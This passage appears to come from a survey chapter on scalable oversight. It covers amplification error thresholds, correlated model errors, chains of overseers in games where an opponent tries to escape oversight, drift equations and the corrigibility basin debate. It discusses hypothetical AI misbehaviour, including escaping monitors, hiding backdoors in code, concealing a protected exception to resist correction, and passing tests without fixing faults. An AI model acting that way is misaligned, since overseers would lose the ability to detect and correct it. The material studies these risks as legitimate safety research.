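In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five small algorithmic tasks, such as repeatedly applying the same reshuffling to 64 items. A hand-written program replaced the person, and a second model learned to imitate the program's choices so that the researchers could consult the program less often. The main model learned each task almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The procedure needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the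 program per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

Accuracy fell slightly with depth in these experiments. The model was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it copied, and that system was a little less accurate on problems one level deeper, which required several correct subanswers. These losses didn't build up into large ones, but the conditions were favorable. Questions about basic facts always got correct answers, and problems became harder only once the model could predict at least 85% of its training answers. The helper was a running average of recent versions of the model, which seemed to steady the training. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks.

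### How errors grow through splitting

Suppose an answer is right only if all five of its subanswers are right, and each subanswer is independently wrong 2% of the time. The answer is then wrong $1 - 0.98^5 = 9.6\%$ of the time. If the next model copies these answers faithfully and serves as the helper one level up, the error rate there is $1 - 0.98^{25}$, or almost 40%, and it rises to 92% at the level after that.

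Voting can reverse this. If three independent copies answer each subquestion and $H$ takes the majority answer, a subanswer is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong. An error rate of $\varepsilon$ per copy becomes $3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3$ per subanswer, so 2% becomes about 0.12%. The full answer is then wrong about 0.6% of the time, which is less than the 2% the helpers started with. The error rate in the next generation is

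$$\varepsilon_{k+1} = 1 - \left(1 - 3\varepsilon_k^2 + 2\varepsilon_k^3\right)^5,$$

which is roughly $15\varepsilon_k^2$ when $\varepsilon_k$ is small. From 0.6% it falls to about 0.05%.

The two sides of the formula are equal at an error rate of about 7.2%. Below this threshold the error rate falls with each generation, and above it the rate rises despite the voting. If the first helpers have an error rate of 10%, the next four generations have rates of 13%, 22%, 48% and 96%.

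Distillation also adds errors. If it adds one percentage point to the error rate in each generation, the threshold falls to about 5.9%, and an error rate that starts below it settles at about 1.2% instead of approaching zero. If it adds two points, the error rate grows from any starting point. Better voting alone can't remove these errors, because distillation adds them after the vote.

The structure of the argument also matters, as it did in prover–estimator debate. If an answer is still correct when one of its five subanswers is wrong, and each subanswer independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the answer is wrong only about 0.4% of the time, even without voting.

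### Copies that fail together

The arithmetic of voting depends on the copies making different mistakes. Suppose that in a share $c$ of cases the three copies are all right or all wrong together, and that otherwise they err independently. The error rate of each subanswer after the vote is then

$$c\,\varepsilon + (1-c)(3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3).$$

If $c = 1$, the vote changes nothing and the answer is again wrong 9.6% of the time. If $c = 0.5$, an error rate of 2% grows to 5.2% after one generation and 14% after two. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the first term dominates and each generation multiplies the error rate by about $5c$. Voting can therefore hold the errors down only if $c$ is below one fifth, which is one divided by the number of subanswers that must all be right. Above that value, no starting error rate is safe, and extra copies don't help because they shrink only the second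 term. Even at $c = 0.1$, the threshold falls from 7.2% to about 4%.

Copies of one model that receive the same question probably share far more than a fifth of their errors. An obvious remedy is to have different models vote, but their mistakes may also coincide. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap from an older one called *error consistency*,

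$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e},$$

where $o$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $e$ is the share that chance would produce given their accuracies. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would coincide in this way on 82% of questions. If they coincide on 91%, then $\kappa = 0.5$, and when one of them is wrong the other is wrong 55% of the time. For voters of equal accuracy, $\kappa$ plays the same part as $c$ in the voting formula. The new measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and takes the models' confidence into account.

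By this measure, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. That is a problem for voting, because a developer would have less varied models to draw on just when answers become hardest to check by hand. The trend comes from models current in early 2025 and could have changed since.

The overlap also biases how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). In a chain of closely related models, each overseer would tend to approve the mistakes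 it shares with its successor.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano treats random and repeatable failures as separate problems. *Reliability amplification* deals with the random ones. It combines several agents that each fail occasionally into a group that fails less often, so that the error rate stays below the threshold.

Counting votes works for questions with one right answer, but many tasks have a range of good answers. If every copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, the copies will rarely agree. In Christiano's scheme, three copies discuss the task and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random from those with the most votes.

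If each copy turns bad with a small probability $\varepsilon$, at least two of the three are bad with a probability of about $3\varepsilon^2$. A single bad copy is much more likely, with a probability of about $3\varepsilon$. If the group then chose at random, it would pick the bad proposal a third of the time, and the total risk would be about $\varepsilon$ again. All the benefit therefore comes from the good copies' ability to recognise a bad proposal. Suppose they recognise it 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise. An error rate of 2% then falls to about 0.3% per subanswer, but an answer that needs five good subanswers fails about 1.5% of the time, which is only slightly below the original 2%.

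Discussion also takes time away from the task, so the group loses some ability. If splitting raises ability by 10 units and multiplies errors by five, while a round of discussion lowers ability by 2 units and divides errors by three, about one and a half rounds cancel the added errors and leave a net gain of about 7 units of ability. With a less favourable ratio, the process would have to give up either ability or reliability. The method also requires copies of roughly equal ability, because a bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could win the discussion.

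Christiano notes that reinforcement learning needs less of this protection than imitation does. If an overseer's verdicts are randomly wrong 1% of the time, the average reward for a terrible action barely changes, and the policy still learns to avoid it. A model trained to imitate the overseer learns to make errors at the same 1% rate.

### Rare inputs that trigger failure

Discussion and voting don't help with inputs on which the model nearly always fails. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time on some question, a majority of three independent copies is wrong 65% of the time. The model may look very reliable on average, so nobody notices the problem until a helper receives one of these inputs.

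In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano calls an input an *attack* if it makes an agent stop cooperating. A clever argument might convince a person to sabotage the project, and the same argument would convince ten copies of that person. *Security amplification* aims to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Each member sees only a small piece of the input, in the hope that the pieces are too simple to contain an attack.

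Christiano measures the complexity of a question by $-\log \mu$, where $\mu$ is the probability that a well-meaning person making up questions at random would produce it. A subquestion like "When did this happen?" can arise from thousands of larger questions, so it is more probable, and therefore simpler, than any of them. If each question has 16 subquestions, the calculation requires that someone who sees one subquestion has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. Repeated splitting would then reduce any question to simple ones, and an attacker would have to find an input that still does harm after all the splitting.

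The plan depends on simple questions being safe, and people can partly test this. Christiano estimates that ten people could try about two million questions a year, and that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. Such a team could therefore check whether 100 million ($10^8$) random questions contain an attack. Christiano would feel fairly safe relying on $10^8$ questions and quite unsafe relying on $10^{30}$, but is unsure at what number in between attacks would begin to appear.

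However, training can apply a lot of selection. Picking the worst of $10^8$ questions corresponds to about 18 nats of optimisation. The policies in the iterated RLHF experiment by Wolf and colleagues moved more than 200 nats from their starting point, although much of that movement may have been unrelated to finding weaknesses.

Christiano is also sure that this definition of complexity is not the right one, and has added a note to an earlier post saying that splitting inputs can't achieve security amplification on its own. One possible obstacle is an argument that convinces a person, still convinces them when they review the steps of their reasoning, and convinces them again when they review that review. No number of further rounds would remove such an argument. Christiano could not think of a plausible example of a wrong argument with this property, and suspected that an argument that passed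 every review might simply be a good one.

### Whether trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the induction itself. He argues that if thousands of decent people each carry out one small step of an enormous computation, and none of them can see what it is for, their good intentions have no influence on it. If the hierarchy designs something that no member understands, no member can tell whether it is dangerous. Yudkowsky doubts that people who each work for a single day could together invent an advanced mathematical method without blindly carrying out such a computation.

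Yudkowsky also worries that the copying may be inexact. An exact imitation of a good person would share that person's values, but a copy that only passes for the person could differ in any way that observers can't detect, and those differences might be dangerous. A model able to imitate a person exactly would probably be so capable that its developer would already need some way to make it safe.

Christiano agrees that a group of well-meaning members can behave badly as a whole, but argues that harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, in which a process searches for whatever scores best and finds a harmful plan. He does not expect perfect imitation, but if $H$ and the helpers avoid starting such a search, an imperfect copy may be less able than the original without being malicious. This argument depends on two further techniques, one that lets a stronger overseer see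 how a weaker model reaches its decisions, and one that makes training robust to unusual inputs. Christiano regards both as hard unsolved problems and has said that proving either impossible would largely settle the matter against the scheme.

*Universality and security amplification* gives an example of how easily a group could start the wrong kind of search. One member asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values, and another asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound harmless, but together they produce a system that pursues the values described, even though the description may be wrong, and has no reason to accept correction. In the discussion below *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano recommends asking what to do *given that this is only a best guess* about the user's values, since the answer would then include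 checking with the user. Two careful readers had misunderstood the original example, which suggests that whoever splits a task into questions would need considerable training. Christiano isn't certain that a whole hierarchy could consistently ask questions this way.

This exchange suggests that the condition about trustworthy helpers is more a claim about what people do when they split tasks than a logical step. The 2018 experiments couldn't test that claim, because a program split the tasks and the tasks left no room for bad intentions.

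### Tasks that resist splitting

Harth uses the name *Factored Cognition Hypothesis* for the assumption that every question has easier subquestions whose answers settle it. Amplification depends on this assumption holding at each increase in difficulty. If the assumption fails at one of them, or if the person can't find the right subquestions, progress may stop there.

Wei Dai raised translation as a difficult case. Fluent translators know much more than they can explain, and can use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence. If each helper sees one or two words, the group loses the skill. Christiano accepts this loss. If the task is split finely enough, the group may know no French and only be able to recommend looking words up in a dictionary. He hopes that a group with limited knowledge but sound reasoning can relearn what it needs from books, data and human experts.

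*Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argues that the loss is more serious than that. (Corrigibility here means, roughly, being helpful to users and willing to leave them in control.) Understanding a request and being helpful may depend on the same kind of unspoken knowledge as translation does. A group that sees only fragments would read requests too literally and miss their ambiguity. Relearning from experts brings back the original dilemma. The group might manipulate the experts in long conversations, but short questions alone won't give it the knowledge it lacks.

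Christiano replies that misunderstanding a user is different from resisting correction. An assistant that breaks into a bank because it doesn't know its user would object has made a mistake of competence, which Christiano thinks is easy to avoid and possible to correct. The scheme has to rule out assistants that hide what they did. This narrows the requirement considerably, but it assumes mistakes can be corrected, which depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow.

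### How long a chain should be

*Nested oversight* keeps the chain of overseers but does not split questions. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely such a chain is to succeed.

They treated each step as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to escape oversight, and rated the players with *Elo* scores, the system used in chess. If the opponent's score is $E_H$ and the overseer's is $E_G$, the overseer wins with probability

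$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Each model received one score as an overseer and another as an opponent. The researchers compared both with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assumed that skill at a game is flat for models too weak to play it, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once there is nothing left to learn.

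The table shows the estimated success of the best chain when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who benefits from greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a hidden killer | Both, the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side | Only the judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | Both, the opponent more | 10.0% |
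| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Mainly the overseer | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks best only because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. In the code game, stronger opponents had an advantage because they were more likely to write a program that worked, not because they hid their flaws better. That advantage should run out once nearly all of their programs work.

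A longer chain makes each step smaller but adds another step that can fail. Suppose general ability helps both sides equally. Let $g$ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and $D$ the gap between their scores in the game. With $n$ steps, the chain holds with probability

$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D - g + g/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

For $g = 500$ and $D = 300$, one step succeeds 15.1% of the time, two steps 18.4%, three 16.4% and four 13.5%, so two is best. When the game strongly favours overseers, the best number of steps approaches $g \ln(10)/400$, or one step for every 174 points. When an overseer is evenly matched with an opponent of the same general ability, a chain lowers the chance of success. For example, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps reduces it from 9.1% to 5.8%.

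In Mafia, debate and the wargame, the best number of steps rose with the gap. In the code game, two steps were best for medium gaps and one step was best for large gaps, because the opponent's skill rises faster than the overseer's and eventually overtakes it.

Engels and colleagues ran only single games and calculated the results for chains of overseers. They never trained a model under oversight and then used it as the next overseer. In their formula, they assume that every win produces a sound overseer for the next step, but detecting that a model is untrustworthy does not make it trustworthy. The opponents were also following instructions to deceive. The ranking of the games and the reasoning about step size are therefore more useful than the percentages, which come from models that were current in early 2025.

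The formula also assumes that the steps fail independently. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when their failures are independent and 90% when they always fail together. Shared mistakes can therefore make a chain without backups look safer, but they also remove the benefit of giving each step a backup.

Even a chain of overseers that rarely fails may not be safe enough if developers have to rely on such chains repeatedly. Engels and colleagues define a *half-life* of control, the time until the chance of having avoided a permanent failure falls to one half. If a new chain is needed every month and each has a 1% chance of failing, the half-life is 69 months.

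### Weak teachers in a chain

Experiments on *weak-to-strong generalisation* train a strong student model on a weaker teacher's labels. The student often becomes more accurate than the teacher, because its earlier training already covered much of the subject and it doesn't copy every mistake. In a chain, each student then provides labels for a larger one.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, built such a chain from models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small network to use the teacher's internal state at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer was correct. They then trained the student only on the answers predicted most likely to be correct. With this filter, the gains accumulated across generations, and as the students grew larger, the chain did better than training them directly on the first teacher's labels.

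In single steps, training on labels that passed the filter worked nearly as well as training on correct answers. On multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations, labels from a teacher that was 52.6% accurate raised the largest student's accuracy from 79.4% to 86.0% when chosen at random and to 87.1% when filtered. Correct answers raised it to 87.0%. About 98% of the labels that passed the filter were right on these questions, but only 69% were right on a set of very hard maths problems.

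The filter learned from correct answers, though to different and often easier questions. It became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles. The chain therefore depended on having some known correct answers and on what the filter learned from them carrying over to new questions. This is easier than knowing the answers to the hard questions, but it becomes more difficult as the tasks move further from anything people can check.

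Simple weak-to-strong training can fail when that distance grows. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that it often left the student worse than its teachers when the new data differed from the data the teachers were trained on. They got better results by combining several teachers and learning during training how much weight to give each one, with more accurate teachers receiving more. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that a student trained on biased teacher labels doesn't converge to the truth, however many labels there are, and that mixing in other biased data generally doesn't fix this.

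The choice of teacher also matters. Across 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the teacher's. A teacher that makes the same mistakes as its student can't correct them and has little to teach it. The most convenient chains use successive sizes of one model family, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues did, but those models are likely to share the most mistakes.

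## Whether deviations shrink or grow

Some mistakes will get past every overseer in a chain, so it matters a great deal whether later rounds reduce them or add to them. Amplification reduced errors only below a threshold, and retraining a judge was guaranteed to converge only if the policy didn't react too strongly to it. Engineers face the same question with thermostats, autopilots and power grids. A controller measures how far a system is from its target and corrects it, but a poorly chosen correction can make the deviation larger. In oversight, the judge measures the deviation and the training algorithm makes the correction.

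### Correcting on stale feedback

Let $x_t$ be the policy's deviation in round $t$. It could be overconfidence, for example, with $x = 10$ meaning that the policy claims to be 90% sure of answers that are right 80% of the time. Each round of training subtracts a share $k$ of the deviation that the judge measured $d$ rounds earlier:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-d}.$$

The delay $d$ exists because people take time to label outputs and developers take time to train a new judge. People also notice some mistakes only after months of use.

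With no delay, each round multiplies the deviation by $1-k$, so it shrinks as long as $k$ is between 0 and 2. With $k = 0.8$, an overconfidence of 10 points falls to 2 and then to 0.4. If the feedback is two rounds old, the same $k$ gives deviations of 10, 2, −6, −14, −15.6, −10.8, 0.4, 12.9 and 21.5. The first correction removes most of the overconfidence, but the next two still respond to the original 10 points. The policy becomes badly underconfident, the trainers react to that too late as well, and each swing is larger than the last.

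For a delay of one round, a deviation that changes by a factor $\lambda$ each round must satisfy $\lambda^2 = \lambda - k$. When $k$ is above one quarter, both solutions are complex and have size $\sqrt{k}$. The deviation then swings back and forth, and the swings change in size by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ per round, so they shrink only if $k$ is below 1. For a delay of $d$ rounds, this limit is $2\sin\left(\pi/(4d+2)\right)$. To avoid overshooting at all, $k$ must not exceed $d^d/(d+1)^{d+1}$, which is much lower.

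| Age of the feedback (rounds) | Strength at which deviations stop shrinking | Strength above which corrections overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Weak correction is not always safe either, because some deviations grow by themselves. Suppose overconfidence would rise by 30% a round if nobody intervened. If feedback is one round old, $k$ must be above 0.3 to overcome the growth and below 1 to avoid growing swings. As the delay gets longer, this range shrinks until no value of $k$ works. With feedback two rounds old, no strength of correction can stabilize a deviation that grows by 50% or more per round.

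### A biased measurement

Now suppose the feedback is fresh but the judge misreads the deviation by a constant amount $b$, so that

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k(x_t + b).$$

The loop settles where the measured deviation is zero, at $x = -b$. If raters prefer confident answers and judge a policy to be well calibrated when it is 5 points overconfident, then $b = -5$ and the policy settles there. Stronger correction within the stable range doesn't change this endpoint. A policy that starts perfectly calibrated becomes overconfident, by 3.75 points after two rounds if $k = 0.5$. Throughout, the judge's readings move towards zero, so the training looks successful.

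If the readings are instead off by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, the policy's deviation ends up with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{k/(2-k)}$. For $\sigma = 10$ points, this comes to 10 points at $k = 1$ but 2.3 points at $k = 0.1$, because small corrections average the error over many readings.

### Correction against steady drift

Oversight may also have to work against a constant pull in the wrong direction. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, represent alignment by a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that AI systems do exactly what people intend. It changes at the rate

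$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = (1-\tau)\,T - \tau\,\eta\,\Delta.$$

Here $T$ is the share of human time that goes into steering and checking AI systems. The gap $\Delta$ is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check (or zero, if people can check more), and $\eta$ is the amount of drift that each unit of this gap causes. Alignment settles where the two terms are equal:

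$$\tau^* = \frac{T}{T + \eta\Delta}.$$

With a correction $T$ of 0.2 and a drift $\eta\Delta$ of 0.05, alignment holds at 0.8. If the correction falls to 0.05, alignment declines toward 0.5, covering half the distance in about seven units of time. With no correction, alignment halves every 14 units and approaches zero.

High alignment requires a lot of oversight in this model. Holding alignment at 0.9 against a drift of 0.05 takes a correction of 0.45. Total human time is 1, so even if people used all of it to oversee AI, alignment would reach only 0.95. If the gap doubles, an alignment of 0.8 falls to 0.67 unless oversight doubles too.

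Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, partly because AI is taking over the junior jobs in which people learn to check work, and because experts' corrections become training data for more capable systems. Using AI to check AI narrows the measured gap but raises $\eta$, because the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks. The paper gives no figure for this effect. If AI checking halved the measured gap and quadrupled $\eta$, drift would double and alignment would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

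One proposal is to cap how much AI a developer deploys so that the amount of unchecked, misaligned work stays below a fixed limit. If alignment fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and people still checked the same share of the work, deployment would have to shrink by 60%.

These numbers only illustrate the equation, since nobody has measured alignment or drift on such a scale. The equation also optimistically assumes, through the factor $1-\tau$, that correction is fastest when alignment is worst. A system can then recover from any low point once people put in the effort. But a badly misaligned system might hide its faults, which would make it the slowest to correct.

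### What control theory could contribute

Control engineers have long dealt with delay, noise and drift, and several recent papers propose applying their methods to AI. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that most alignment research reports observations about particular models and lacks general guarantees. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to society, each with its own measurements and controls, so that researchers can study how a correction in one layer affects the others. In one toy example, training adjusts a model's parameters to keep a behaviour score, such as toxicity, near a target. The example assumes that the score is a known function of the parameters plus noise that averages zero. If the score came from a judge with systematic errors, the noise would not average zero, and training would settle on the wrong behaviour, as in the biased loop above.

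*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) proposes shortening the delay in correction. It describes a generative model as a set of nested processes that run along the text, through the network's layers, over the steps of generation and across exchanges with the outside world. Retraining is the slowest way to correct such a system. A controller that acts while the model is running could respond within a single answer, including in situations nobody foresaw during training. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that engineers made jet engines safe without a complete theory of them, by sensing and correcting a few important quantities.

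Researchers do not agree on what stability means. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, note that some AI researchers call a model stable if it copes with changes in its data, while control engineers use the term for how a system behaves over time. They want general definitions of stability and robustness that researchers can adapt to particular kinds of AI.

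This analysis assumes that someone can measure the deviation. Control theory can help a developer use that measurement well, but it can't supply it. A gauge measures an engine's temperature, and software can score text for toxicity with tolerable accuracy, but no comparable measure exists for whether a model is honest about work its overseer can't check.

### Measuring from the original model

A developer with a usable measurement still has to decide what to compare each new version with. Suppose each version differs from the previous one by 0.05 on some scale, and an alarm goes off at 0.44. Comparing each version with the previous one never sets off the alarm, and gives the same result whether the changes add up or partly cancel. Comparing each version with the original shows the total change. If all the changes go in the same direction, the alarm goes off in the ninth round. If they go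 in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the total after 20 rounds is only about 0.22.

For this reason, *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measures drift from the original model. The paper adds that large, erratic differences between neighbouring versions can mask a slow trend. Its *Goal Drift Index* is a weighted sum of changes in the meaning (weight 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), format (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12) of the model's responses.

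The test used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 189 tasks, each with up to 20 cycles of improvement. In each cycle, the model received a new prompt with feedback on its last answer, without being retrained. The quality score rose by 18% on programming, 17% on maths and 4% on questions that test truthfulness. The index rose for three to five cycles and then levelled off below the alarm threshold of 0.44. This is encouraging, but the feedback drew on correct answers, and the paper gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%.

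The index measures change rather than harm. Correcting a faulty program raises it, while the index is zero for a model that starts misaligned and does not change. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not reveal a bad baseline. Measuring from a fixed point guards against slow drift but does not correct any bias in the starting model.

### A system that helps to correct itself

So far, all the correction has come from outside the system. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that a suitable system would supply some of the correction itself. A corrigible agent, in this sense, leaves people in control and helps them find out whether they built it correctly.

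Most agents would prefer successors that share their own goals. If an agent has a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion will probably persist in the systems it helps to build, and it may get worse. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would want a better approximation. Many different starting points therefore lead towards the same place, and Christiano calls this set of starting points a "broad basin of attraction". On this view, small missteps in developing AI correct themselves.

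For example, suppose a coding assistant overrates code changes that have tidy summaries, and it is helping to prepare training data for its successor. A corrigible assistant that noticed this bias would tell the developers. It would only need to know that they would want to hear about the problem, not exactly what good code is.

The argument assumes that some of the overseer's preferences are easy to predict. An agent doesn't need a detailed model of someone to know that they want the off switch to work and don't want to be misled. Christiano contrasts such an agent with one that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term goals. A slight difference in those goals could lead the second agent to work against the overseer.

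The basin also matters for amplification. A growing group of helpers may drift from its members' values, but it will keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift is large enough to destroy its corrigibility. Developers would then have to prevent occasional serious failures, but not every small deviation.

A change to the drift equation shows how this could work and when it would not. Suppose the system's help with correction is proportional to its alignment, and drift removes a constant amount $\delta$ per unit of time, as in a simpler equation that Catalini and colleagues also give. Then

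$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = c\,\tau(1-\tau) - \delta.$$

With $c = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.032$, the basin is broad: alignment settles at 0.8 from any starting point above 0.2, and collapses from any point below. If $\delta$ is 0.048, the basin starts at 0.4 and alignment settles at only 0.6. If $\delta$ is above 0.05, there is no basin, and even a perfectly aligned system declines. The basin's breadth depends on both how fast the system drifts and how helpful it is.

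Christiano calls the argument "not at all formal" and attaches several conditions to it. Some small changes to a mind would certainly destroy its corrigibility, so developers must design systems in which such changes are unlikely. The argument mostly concerns situations like those in training. Learned corrigibility doesn't protect a model against unusual inputs on which the learning fails.

### Running out of visible faults

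The most detailed case against the basin, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025), concerns how engineers would find the faults. It compares developing corrigible AI to building a new type of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The tests reveal leaks, drag and bad handling, which the builders fix. But the customer needs a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Most of the work is understanding how the ocean differs from the lake, and more tests on the lake don't help with that.

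Some faults in an AI system might stay hidden until it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought carefully about why it does what it does. Gillen gives three examples. An agent's good behaviour might rest on habits that it would drop once it examined them. It might seek the approval of an imagined overseer, but only on matters where it thinks the overseer knows more, so the overseer's influence would fade as the agent learned more. It might also have an ambition that would not affect its behaviour until achieving it became realistic.

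The usual way of fixing a fault adds to the problem. Developers train the model against examples of the bad behaviour until it stops, but they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the model to pass the test. Safety data mostly taught the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to pass the test.

A control loop with a biased measurement stops correcting when the visible deviation reaches zero, so any deviation the tests can't detect remains. A corrigible AI would willingly report its hidden faults, but Gillen argues that, like the researchers, it would mostly be guessing about its future behaviour.

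One reply is that the AI could notice a change in itself as it happens and report it while it still wants to, so it doesn't have to predict everything. Gillen accepted that this could work for gradual changes, such as a growing awareness of how little the overseer knows. But an agent may stop endorsing a habit as soon as it thinks about it, which leaves no time for a warning. Others in the discussion answered that people often keep a habit long after they have stopped endorsing it, and that people who lose their religion usually do so in stages. Gillen granted that the analogy is decent but argued that an AI that can modify itself has more ways to act on a change of mind.

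How much this reply helps depends on how suddenly an AI's motives can change, and human examples are weak evidence about that. Gillen concludes that the iterative approach is "near guaranteed to fail" by listing design faults that could pass every test and roughly judging how likely each one is. Gillen concedes that this method can overestimate the risk by including far-fetched faults, or underestimate it by missing real ones. The ship analogy supports the more modest claim that passing tests provides little assurance unless developers understand how later conditions will differ.

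### An overseer with mistaken values

Even a perfectly corrigible agent can only follow its actual overseer. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Wei Dai, 2022) treats the person and the AI together as a single agent, whose values may differ from those the person would hold after careful reflection. The person might give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their beliefs or prefer advisers who agree with them. A corrigible AI would help this person get what they want without necessarily correcting any of these tendencies.

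Dai concludes that safety seems to require a second basin, in which people with mistaken values gradually come to hold better ones. If that basin exists, it might also correct an AI that tries to learn human values directly and gets them slightly wrong. Corrigibility would then lose much of its advantage over that approach.

Defenders reply that corrigibility keeps options open, while an AI that acts on its best guess about human values may make that guess permanent. Dai doubts this difference is reliable. People with bad habits of thought could make their mistakes permanent with a corrigible AI's help, whereas researchers might be able to inspect the values another kind of AI had learned and spot errors in them.

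If corrigibility means deferring to users as they are now, the AI can move the target it is supposed to approach, because its advice affects what users will want next. A rule against manipulation helps with deliberate cases, but ordinary conversation also changes people's minds.

Whether this counts against the basin depends on what the basin is supposed to ensure. Christiano's argument is about an AI's relationship to its overseer, and it can hold even if the overseer is wrong about what matters. But it doesn't follow that the overseer and the AI together will reach a good outcome.

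### Corrigibility without a meter

Corrigibility depends partly on *why* a system acts, and nobody has a way to score that, so developers can't train for it directly. If they could measure it, training to reduce the measured error would correct drift in every direction that affected the measurement, however complicated the model. Without that measurement, the basin of attraction around corrigibility depends on the system monitoring itself. The system has to understand what corrigibility is, want to stay corrigible and know itself well enough to notice when it is changing. Learning can alter any of these, including the ability to notice changes.

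Suppose an AI learns that its supervisor cares deeply about a friend, and comes to care about the friend too. It decides to follow every instruction except any that would harm the friend. Such an instruction will probably never come, but the AI now has a reason to resist anyone who tries to remove the exception, and perhaps to conceal it.

Critics add that a complex system can change in many ways, and that every change that matters must be correctable. If there were 1,000 independent kinds of change and each had a 0.1% chance of escaping correction, there would be a 63% chance that at least one escaped.

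Defenders reject this arithmetic because the chances are not independent. A single argument can cover infinitely many cases, as when one proof shows that 1 + 1 is not 3, 4 or any larger number. An AI that understands what its overseer wants would avoid all 1,000 changes for the same reason. It also chooses its modifications deliberately, much as people seldom break glasses even though most ways of handling a glass would break it.

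They also offer the analogy of a space probe that its operators can reach only by radio. If the probe listens for instructions and reprograms itself as instructed, the operators can change almost anything about it, including the programming language it accepts. An awkward language makes this harder, but the operators can use it to install a better one. Similarly, people could politely ask an AI that obeys only polite requests to start obeying all requests. The operators' own wish to improve the system pulls it back to the centre of the basin.

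The analogy works well for quirks that leave the radio link intact. It also shows where the basin ends, since one faulty upload can stop the probe from responding to any later signal. The AI with a protected friend is close to that boundary because it still accepts nearly every instruction but refuses the one that would repair it.

The two sides are partly defending different claims. A corrigible system might reliably stay corrigible even if a system with rough, incomplete corrigibility does not become fully corrigible. The probe shows how that improvement could happen when the flaws are of a convenient kind. The story about the friend gives a reason to doubt that a corrigible system would stay corrigible. Christiano himself treats the basin as something still to be established. In the discussion below *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he proposes first learning to avoid incorrigible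 behaviour reliably, then working out whether and in what sense this creates a basin, and finally making systems competent enough to be inside it.

### Evidence that could separate the views

So far, little direct evidence shows whether deviations shrink or grow. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, said in an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers had tested the idea. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) presents a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates, using the reward an agent predicts it would get if it could prevent updates without losing any reward. This could make outside correction easier, but the basin requires the system to actively improve its successors, not just accept updates. When Kenton and colleagues trained away a prompted tendency to give wrong answers, the correction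 came from the training rewards, so that result doesn't show self-correction either.

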